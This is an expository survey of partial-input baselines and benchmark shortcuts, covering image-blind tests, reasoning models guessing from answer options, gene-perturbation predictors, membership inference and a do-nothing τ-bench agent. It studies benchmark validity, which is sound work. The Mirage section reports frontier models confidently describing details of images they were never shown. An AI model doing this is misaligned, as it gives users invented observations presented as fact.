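Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might make them better at exploiting clues in the answer options and gives researchers some evidence of how they reached an answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations when the models saw the question and options (the paper's introduction gives 27), and in 15 of 36 when they saw only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without the questions, where guessing would give 25%. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

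They also classified the strategies in 180 reasoning texts that three models produced on ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed a question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it chose the right option and 9% of those where it chose a wrong one. The gap between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has found the right question will usually choose the right option. The 83% itself is better evidence. It is twice the share for LLaMA-2 a year earlier, although the two studies selected their cases differently.

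All this assumes that the model's written reasoning reflects how it chooses an answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways and treat the written reasoning as soft evidence. Editing the options, much as Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises, gives firmer evidence. In one ARC question, the task is to choose the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not from a kitchen. When the engine was replaced with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle, which is wrong. One example proves little about the benchmark, but the method would work on a large sample.

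Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and reached a less charitable conclusion. Given only the answer options, every reasoning model beat guessing by more than any non-reasoning model did. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning often fails to help. Balepur and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, either by switching it on and off or by prompting for it, while Raman and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in size, age and training.

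They also measured how much the options help a model that does see the question. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly without options. If it guesses among four options on the rest, it should score 60% + 40%/4 = 70%. If it scores 90%, they count the other 20 points as exploitation. Before this correction, all models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without. Some of the excess is probably harmless, since options also show how precise an answer should be and what form it should take.

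Stronger models appear to get fewer of their points from ruling out wrong options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options of several questions about the same text, which gave each question many more plausible wrong answers. On one reading test, this lowered the score of the strongest of eleven models by 3 points and that of the weakest by 24.

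### What each result supports

The table assumes a baseline with enough training data and tuning, and a known chance level.

| Result | About the dataset | About a full-input model |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline beats chance | One part of the input predicts the label. The items themselves have to show whether this is a shortcut or relevant knowledge. | A score no higher than the baseline's is no evidence that it uses the other part. It may use it anyway. |
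| The baseline is at chance and the full-input model does well | This part gives little away by itself. The other part may contain the answer, or the two together may contain a trivial code. | It uses the hidden part, but not necessarily by reasoning. |
| Both are near chance | The items may be very hard, mislabelled or badly matched to the training data. | No evidence of the ability, and none that the model could not learn it. |
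| The full-input model clearly beats a strong baseline | The hidden part adds information that this model can use. | It uses the hidden part on at least some items. |
| The model's answers follow edits to the hidden part | Nothing about how many of the original items need that part. | It can use the hidden part on items like the edited ones. |
| A model answers from the options and guesses the right question | The options reveal the question, so the item is solvable without it. | It can reconstruct the question. It may still have chosen its answer in some other way. |

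## How much of an image benchmark can be answered without the image?

In a blind test, a model gets the question and any answer options, but no image. The vision-blind gap is its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. This gap varies widely between datasets. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) collected questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across these domains.

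Ahmed and colleagues also explain why a trained model may answer even when the image is missing. For a question Q, image V and answer A, the best model that ignores the image has a training loss only I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model that uses it, where I(A; V | Q) is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the text nearly determines the answer, ignoring the image barely raises the loss. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so models never learn to decline them. This argument shows that a model can learn to ignore images, but finding out whether a given model does so requires testing it.

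Some models cannot run without an image, so *HumanVQA* (2026) gave eight such models a plain grey picture. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares a grey picture with one taken at random from the same benchmark. The random picture can mislead a model, so a drop in accuracy may reflect bad evidence as well as the loss of good evidence. Using no picture or a grey one is therefore a cleaner test of how much can be answered from the text alone.

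### Knowledge and regularities

A model can answer without the image for two main reasons, which Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) call knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. For example, a language model can use a knowledge-based shortcut to answer a question about the height of a refrigerator, because refrigerators are all about the same height and the model has read about them in training.

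Statistical shortcuts come from the way a particular benchmark was built. VSI-Bench asks about the layout and contents of rooms shown in videos, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42. A model can learn these patterns by seeing enough of the questions and answers, but not from general reading.

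### Four frontier models without pictures

In *Mirage*, the most widely discussed blind test of 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). For each model and benchmark, they divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

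Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and gave them to models without any images. On average, the models described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time, without any sign of doubt. The researchers call such answers mirages. For example, when asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

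*Mirage* also makes the stronger claim that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. The paper's counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest model for which it gives them. On MicroVQA, the model answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. These counts come from a later part of the study and may be from separate runs, but they still make the claim unreliable for this model.

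### Subtracting the guesses

A more general problem is that the headline ratio includes lucky guesses. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model scores 60% with the images and 42% without. The ratio is 42/60, or 0.70. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with the images and 17 points above chance without them, which gives a ratio of 17/35, or 0.49. If the model had learned nothing from the text, it would still score about 25% without the images, and the headline ratio would be 25/60, or 0.42.

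*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives the corrected ratio as

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

where a_blind and a_image are the two accuracies and c is the accuracy of random guessing. This follows from the guessing formula in the previous section, which gives the share of items a model can solve as (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) when there are k options. Dividing the blind share by the sighted share cancels the lower part of the fraction and leaves ρ.

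The correction can greatly change how benchmarks compare. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the uncorrected ratios were 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After correction they were 0.27 and 0.66. The two BLINK ratios imply that the model scored only about 1.3 times the guessing rate even with the images, and that most of its score without them was luck.

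In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues give enough counts to apply the correction to three of the benchmarks. They list five options per question for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro, so the table uses guessing rates of 20% for the first two and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
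| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
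| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Correcting for chance lowers the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.47. These models therefore got a little under half of their above-chance accuracy without images, which is still a lot for benchmarks of visual understanding. The correction probably matters most for VQA-RAD, where every question in the test has a yes-or-no answer. A model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them, scoring 50%, has an uncorrected ratio of 0.67 and a corrected ratio of 0. Some of the apparent weakness of medical benchmarks may therefore come from the answer format.

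The corrected ratio also has limits. It subtracts only the accuracy expected from uniform guessing, and always giving the most common answer may score higher. It also depends on how well the model reads the images. If a new model reads them better but gets the same questions right without them, its ratio falls even though the benchmark has not changed. Researchers should therefore report the blind accuracy and the gap along with the ratio.

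Guessing doesn't explain all of the accuracy that models keep without images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* tested two models on free-form questions from ViRL39K, a collection used to train models. These questions have no options to choose from, so c is taken as zero. Without the images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both models scored exactly zero without images on a separate task that requires locating things in the picture.

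### What the model is told about the missing picture

In the blind runs above, Asadi and colleagues left the prompts unchanged, so the MicroVQA prompt still included the instruction to answer "based on the microscopy image". They then reran GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess and the reason for it. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the unchanged prompt in 23 subjects, lower in five and equal in two.

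Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model works in two modes. It uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if it had an image, but answers more cautiously and misses those patterns when its answer is framed as a guess. That is possible, but the experiment used a single model, and the added instruction changed several things at once. A request to justify the answer could change the result by itself. *Mirage Probes* (2026) suggests dividing mirages into those that involve something like a false image inside the model and those that come from textual bias, and leaves the causal test to later work.

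Benchmark designers often look for items that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Whichever explanation is right, this can miss items that the same model would answer correctly if the prompt didn't mention the missing image. A blind score is therefore a lower bound on how much of the benchmark can be answered from text. To measure the dataset, it makes sense to try several prompts, require an answer, and keep the highest score.

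Telling the model it may decline lowers the score further. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested how often models refuse questions that the accompanying photograph cannot answer. When asked only the question, eight open models declined 11.4% of the time on average and three closed ones 16.3%. When asked to judge whether the question could be answered, the same models recognised 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable ones. Refusals usually count as wrong answers, so a dataset can look sound in a blind test only because the prompt encouraged refusals. Refusing is the right behaviour when an image fails to load, but testing for it requires a different prompt from testing a dataset.

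Gemini-3-Pro also scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt included the dataset's name. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model learned the datasets' patterns from public training splits or from test items that leaked onto the web.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The blind tests so far used models without further training. Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On the private test set, the model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions in its original training.

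This is a partial-input baseline in the older sense, like the hypothesis-only models for SNLI, and it is strong evidence that many ReXVQA answers can be predicted from the text. It is weak evidence about whether the frontier models or the radiologists used the X-rays, because the small model was fine-tuned on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists had no such practice. A fairer comparison would give an image-reading model the same fine-tuning and measure how much the images add.

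### Training on four fifths of the test set

Most image benchmarks have no training set, so Brown and colleagues train a text-only baseline on the test set itself. They split the test questions at random into five parts, fine-tune Qwen2-7B on the text and correct answers of four parts, and score it on the text of the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is scored by a model that did not train on it. They then compare the average score with that of the same model before fine-tuning, also without images.

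For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The last column gives ordinary accuracy for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on the multiple-choice questions only, so it is not directly comparable with the other columns.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change | GPT-4o, blind |
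|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions teaches a language model little about the world. If its score on unseen questions rises sharply, it must have learned a pattern that the questions share, such as "2" often being the right answer. The rise in score therefore reflects such patterns, while a score achieved without images or fine-tuning mostly reflects prior knowledge. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions are built from templates, have many of these patterns. On MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects, fine-tuning on some questions did not help with the others, but GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one fine-tuned, answered more than half of the questions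 without the images.

An experiment on LLaVA-OneVision, a family of vision-language models, with language models of three sizes supports the same conclusion. On MMMU, using a larger language model, still without images, raised the score by more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, scores without images stayed flat as the language model grew.

The method can also reveal weaknesses that a plain blind test misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that require the image, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores look like guessing among four options. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. A model fine-tuned on other questions from the VSI-Bench templates could learn the same patterns without seeing the test set.

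The MMMU result is less clear-cut than the table suggests. If the score is accuracy instead of probability, training raises it by 5.4 points, about as much as on MMStar, though some of that gain may come from learning the answer format. The method also trains on fewer than 700 of MMMU's 847 multiple-choice questions, compared with about 4,100 questions for VSI-Bench, so it would miss a pattern that takes thousands of examples to learn. On VSI-Bench, the method could instead overstate how much can be answered without the video. Several questions can concern the same video, and random splitting puts some of them in training and others in the held-out part. An answer about one room may then help the model with another question about the same room, and a model trained only on other rooms would not have that help.

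The two sources of success also overlap. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on hand-made features of the questions. To estimate an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of such objects in the training answers. This works for dishwashers, for example, because they are nearly all the same size, which a language model may already know. The test-set experiment shows how a particular model got its answers, but it can't sort every item into one class or the other.

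### From averages to single items

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested which individual items in 18 vision-language benchmarks could be answered without the image. Five inexpensive models from different companies each answered all 23,250 items eight times from the text alone. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, close to GPT-4o's result. Yuan and colleagues classed an item as solvable from text if the models' average accuracy on it exceeded 80% for a yes-or-no question or 50% for any other, and 40.7% of the items met that standard.

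Like the repeated training runs of Faber and colleagues, the forty answers per item are not independent guesses. If all five models favour the same one of four options for no good reason, that option will still be right about a quarter of the time. Some of the 40.7% will be items the models got right this way. On the other hand, stronger models would probably find more items that can be answered from the text alone.

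An item can also raise the blind score without being solvable from text. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions with diagrams, charts or traffic scenes. A language model and human checkers judged that the text was enough to determine the answer in only 7.26% of them. Yet without the pictures, five proprietary models averaged 51.47% and Gemini-3-Pro reached 64.01%, while guessing would give 25.92%. These findings are compatible because a model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing between the other two, even if no question's text determines its answer.

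With the question as text and the picture supplied separately, the same five models averaged about 72.7%. The uncorrected ratio is therefore 0.71, similar to those in *Mirage*, and the corrected ratio is 0.55. Dang and colleagues sorted two models' blind answers by hand and found that the models had mostly used subject knowledge and elimination. They also looked for memorised exam questions. Gemini-3-Pro's output labelled 253 questions as remembered, but the model was right on only 54% of those, and only 56 matched the original exam. This makes large-scale memorisation less likely, though a model could have memorised a question without its output indicating it.

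The blind test covers two of four possible conditions, the question with the image and the question without it. The model can also get the image without the question, or neither. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports all four for a medical benchmark, with the answer options always shown. One version of Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, scored:

| | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Options only** | 31.4% | 47.9% |
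| **Question and options** | 56.6% | 68.0% |

The image adds 16.5 points without the question and 11.4 with it, so the question also provides part of what the image contributes. An ordinary blind test would show only the 11.4-point gain.

SRCoD, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 for vision-language benchmarks, uses the same four conditions to diagnose single items. For each item, it estimates the chance of a right answer with neither source (p₀), the image only (p_v), the text only (p_t) and both (p_vt), then computes four scores:

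- redundant: the smaller of p_v and p_t, minus p₀
- mainly visual: p_v minus the larger of p_t and p₀
- mainly textual: p_t minus the larger of p_v and p₀
- synergistic: p_vt minus the larger of p_v and p_t

The largest score determines the label. If the four chances are 25%, 30%, 70% and 75%, the scores are 5, −40, 40 and 5 points, so the item is mainly textual. If they are 25%, 28%, 30% and 80%, the synergistic score is by far the largest, at 50 points. One real item asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted. SRCoD labels it redundant because either the text or the map identifies the state.

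A blind test gives a fair picture of a benchmark as a whole, but labels for single items remain unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues used the plain differences in accuracy between the four conditions, the label agreed with human judgement in 41.5% of cases, compared with 25% for random labels. SRCoD reached 61.3%. The human labels are also imperfect, because whether a person can answer from the text depends on what that person knows. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a pool of models with little understanding of a subject, such as molecular diagrams, can distort the diagnosis.

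### Benchmarks that pass

Some recent benchmarks require the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about things people infer at a glance from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The strongest of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%, so the low blind score can't be due to broken or unanswerable questions.

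The answers are free-form, so there are no options to eliminate, and the remaining blind score looks mostly like luck. GPT-6 Astra tried each question three times without the picture, and got 67 right at least once but only four right every time. Many of these questions have two possible answers, such as left or right. The reported figures imply that the model got about 35 questions right once and about 28 right twice, which is roughly what coin flips on about 70 questions would produce. A few questions do contain clues to their answers. For example, when asked what created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, the model correctly answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow.

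The blind score of 6.6% may be too low, because the prompt told the model not to guess and to say if it lacked information. The model still guessed on some questions, and may have declined others it could have got right. Rerunning the test with an answer required for every question would settle this. But the blind score would have to rise several times over to come near 53.6%, so the conclusion is unlikely to change.

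*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a second benchmark of this kind. On its basic questions, models scored 40–69% with the images and 5–9% without them.

Passing a blind test shows that a benchmark requires some information from the image, but this may be much less than its designers intended. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks, including POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. Without an image, every model scored close to chance on all three. But when Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the pieces that a model splits each POPE image into, two of the models lost only about three points.

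They then blacked out just the object in question. When asked whether the object was there, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" in 90% of cases, down from 96% with the object visible. The black patch has the object's outline, so this partly tests silhouette recognition. Covering a whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 74%. In a stricter version, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, so "no" was always the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases, presumably because the rest of the scene made the original object likely.

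## How do baseline-solvable items distort claims of progress?

A benchmark score is an average over items, and every item that a partial-input baseline can solve leaves less room for the others to affect it. Suppose a share s of the items is baseline-solvable, and a model gets all of those right plus a fraction a of the rest. Its score is

score = s + (1 − s)a

In tests by Faber and colleagues, at least one single-source model solved 93% of the items in MAG-CS and 74% of those in Cora. If a new model also solves all of these items, raising its accuracy on the remaining items from 0 to 50% lifts its total score from 93% to 96.5% on MAG-CS, a gain of 3.5 points, and from 74% to 87% on Cora, a gain of 13 points. The same improvement on the remaining items therefore looks almost four times as large on Cora.

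### When a real difference disappears

Scores also have sampling error, since a different set of test items would give a slightly different result. The table is based on two models that get 40% and 50% of the remaining items right. Both are tested on 1,000 items, and their mistakes on the remaining items are assumed to be independent.

| | s = 0.93 | s = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that no baseline solves | 70 | 260 |
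| Of these, the weaker model gets right | 28 | 104 |
| Of these, the better model gets right | 35 | 130 |
| Difference in score | 0.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 95% margin of error on the difference | ±1.1 points | ±2.2 points |

Only the 2.6-point difference exceeds its margin. Detecting this gap in ability takes about 190 items that no baseline solves, which means about 2,700 items in total when s = 0.93 and about 720 when s = 0.74.

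Comparing the models item by item can help. If the better model correctly answers all 28 items that the weaker model does, plus seven more, then the same model is right on all seven items where they differ. That would happen only 1.6% of the time if each difference were a coin flip. But this comparison requires each model's answer to each item, and results tables usually give only totals.

Leaderboard rankings can be much less certain than they appear. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recalculated the results for BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. They accounted for sampling error and for an estimated 11.65% of the reference answers being wrong. The first-place method, which scored 74.9%, could belong anywhere from first to 13th, and the tenth-place method anywhere from first to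 32nd.

### A better reader can outrank a better combiner

So far the models have got every baseline-solvable item right. Real models usually miss some of them, as the GCN on Cora seems to. If b is the share of baseline-solvable items that a model gets right, its score becomes

score = sb + (1 − s)a

One extra point of b is then worth s/(1 − s) extra points of a, which is about 13 points when s = 0.93 and just under 3 when s = 0.74. In the next table, one model is better at reading a single source and the other at the items that no single source solves.

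| | Baseline-solvable items right (b) | Other items right (a) | Score if s = 0.93 | Score if s = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reader | 99% | 20% | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Better combiner | 96% | 50% | 92.8% | 84.0% |

With s = 0.93, the better reader scores higher overall, although it solves less than half as many of the items that might require both sources. A new GNN could therefore set a record on MAG-CS by processing keywords slightly better, while the paper attributes the gain to a new way of passing messages along the links.

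### A twenty-point gain on VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues measured this distortion on VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos. They used the benchmark's templates to write 10,000 new questions about other rooms and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on them. They then tested the model with and without the videos.

| | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
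| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

Someone who saw only the first column might conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space. But its score rose almost as much when it couldn't see the rooms, so very little of the gain can be credited to vision. No test question had leaked, but the new questions shared the test's regularities. (The 1.6 points are not an exact measure of what the model learned about vision, because with the video present it may look at things it could also have guessed.)

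Without any video, the fine-tuned model outscored four of the six other models, all of which had the video. Two of these leads were about a point, which is within sampling error on 5,130 questions. The other two, over LLaVA-OneVision-7B and the original LLaVA-Video-7B, were about eight or nine points.

Model rankings can also depend on the guessable questions. Three models from the InternVL family scored 45.3, 44.0 and 43.6 with video. Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions, mostly ones whose answers were easy to predict from statistics. On the remaining questions, the last-place model came first, with 41.5 against 38.4 and 37.5 for the other two. The removal also changed the mix of question types, which may explain part of the reversal.

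### Untrained networks and small datasets

A paper can also credit a training method with results that the network would have produced without it. Graph contrastive learning trains a GNN without labels. A common version makes altered copies of each graph, for example by deleting some links, and trains the network to represent copies of the same graph similarly and different graphs differently. A simple classifier then learns the labels from these representations, while the GNN's weights stay fixed.

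*Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines* (Khanna, Gökmen and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods with baselines that skip the contrastive training. One baseline was the same kind of GNN with its random starting weights. Another, a structure-only baseline, described each graph with seven numbers: its number of nodes, its average degree and a five-bar histogram of degrees. The untrained GNN gets both features and links, so it is not a partial-input baseline, but it shows how much of the score comes from the training.

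On seven small datasets, including Mutag with 188 graphs and Proteins with 1,113, each of the four contrastive methods lost to a simple baseline at least some of the time. The seven-number baseline was the best of the baselines overall and came close to the contrastive methods on most datasets. So when contrastive methods scored well on these datasets, their training got credit for information that is available from a graph's size and degrees, or from a random network.

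The results changed with dataset size. On MolHIV, which has 41,127 molecules, Khanna and colleagues trained one of the methods, GraphCL, on subsets from 1% to 100% of the training data. Up to about 4,000 molecules, both baselines could match or beat it. Beyond about 4,500, GraphCL was ahead, but its lead levelled off at about two points of ROC AUC, even with the full 33,000 training molecules. Contrastive training does help on MolHIV, and a dataset the size of Proteins would have been too small to show it, though the threshold probably differs between datasets. The experiment can't separate the effect of more graphs for contrastive training from the effect of more labels for the classifier, because both increased together.

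Results on artificial graphs were less regular. Each graph combined one of six patterns, which determined the label, with a random tree that made the pattern harder to find. With medium-sized trees, the baselines beat GraphCL at 600 graphs, but GraphCL overtook them as the dataset grew. With small or large trees, GraphCL led at every dataset size. The untrained network's performance kept improving as the classifier was trained on more labels, while performance with the seven numbers levelled off early.

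### Adding up the effects of two genes

Biologists can switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't test every combination, so several groups have built deep networks to predict the results. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, published in *Nature Methods*. Five were foundation models, which first learn from large collections of single-cell data and are then adapted to a particular task.

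The first test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The networks trained on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. Their main baseline needs no training on pairs and just adds the two single-gene effects:

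prediction for A and B together = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A and y_B are the log-scale activity levels after activating each gene alone, and y₀ gives the levels in untreated cells. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this sum on the 1,000 most active genes.

The sum does well because most effects are additive. Of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene in the full experiment, only 5,035 (about 4%) differed clearly from the additive prediction. A low overall error is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how genes interact. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored the networks on finding those interactions, none did better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

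The "no change" baseline makes some sense because the most common interactions were those where the combined effect was weaker than the sum of the separate effects. If two genes each raise the activity of a third by 2 units, the additive expectation is 4 and the baseline predicts 0, which counts as predicting a weaker-than-additive effect. The networks also mostly predicted this kind of interaction, and they rarely found effects stronger than the sum.

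In the second test, models had to predict the effect of disturbing a gene that had not been disturbed in the training data. No deep network consistently beat a partial-input baseline that ignored the gene's identity and always predicted the average of all the training results.

The papers that introduced three of the networks claimed that they could predict the effects of unseen genes. Two of the three are foundation models, which were supposed to do this using relationships between genes learned in pretraining. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some of the original comparisons were too easy. In one paper, the linear baseline seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. In their own tests, pretraining on general cell data helped only slightly more than random numbers, while a linear model that had learned from another gene-disturbance experiment consistently performed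 best. Their study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that beats the best deep models, and *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) looks for the cause inside one widely used design. It reports that the first attention layer of the design's prediction network adds nearly the same vector to every untreated cell. The network poorly predicts responses that require a direction this layer can't produce.

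The result depends partly on the metric. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. For disturbances to unseen single genes, the correlation between predicted and measured activity levels exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, with little difference between models. Scores were highest when the disturbance had a small effect, because the cells then look much like untreated ones, which makes these cases the field's baseline-solvable items. When methods were scored on the change from untreated cells, scores were higher for large effects. PerturbNet was better than the other methods at identifying which genes had changed, for both single-gene and combined disturbances, but no method generalized consistently to new cell types.

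*Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects* (Zhu and Jerby, 2025) also finds that common metrics make trivial models look predictive, and it presents a new model that outperforms two of the earlier networks. The 2025 result is therefore best read as applying to particular models and tests, not as proof that deep learning can't do the task.

### Telling old text from new

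Membership inference means working out whether a model was trained on a given text or image. People want to use it to detect copyrighted training data, for example. To test a method, researchers need items the model was trained on (members) and items it wasn't (non-members). For large models, they usually have to assemble the two groups after training, from different places or dates.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members without using the model. A method that never queries the model should do no better than guessing, but theirs beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined. The table shows six of them. "Found at 5%" means the share of members a method identifies while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members.

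| Dataset | Metric | Best published method | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Found at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | ROC AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | ROC AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| arXiv, neighbouring months | Found at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI | Found at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg | Found at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 found 52.3% of the members, and a word-counting classifier found almost all of them. The books in the Gutenberg dataset have matched publication years, but Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the front of its files, including a link that went from ".htm" to ".html". A baseline using only the text of the books still found 16.6% of the members.

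Published methods were credited with detecting traces of training data in a model, but dates and formatting were enough to get the same scores. The error also affects studies that build on these datasets, such as one on whether watermarking a model's output changes the results of membership inference.

Some of the margins are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg and monthly arXiv datasets, so comparisons on those two are not exact. Even a tie counts against the published methods, because they could query the model and the baseline could not. These results don't prove that the methods detect nothing, because a method might pick up a real trace of training on some items while exploiting dates less well than a word counter does.

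### An agent that does nothing

In τ-bench, an AI agent plays a customer-service worker who must follow company rules while looking up and changing information in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse these requests, and the benchmark checks this by testing whether the database is unchanged.

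Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. When a request should be refused, the benchmark gives an agent that does nothing the same credit as one that checks the ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal. Some of the GPT-4o agent's passes on airline tasks may therefore reflect a failure to act rather than knowledge of the rules.

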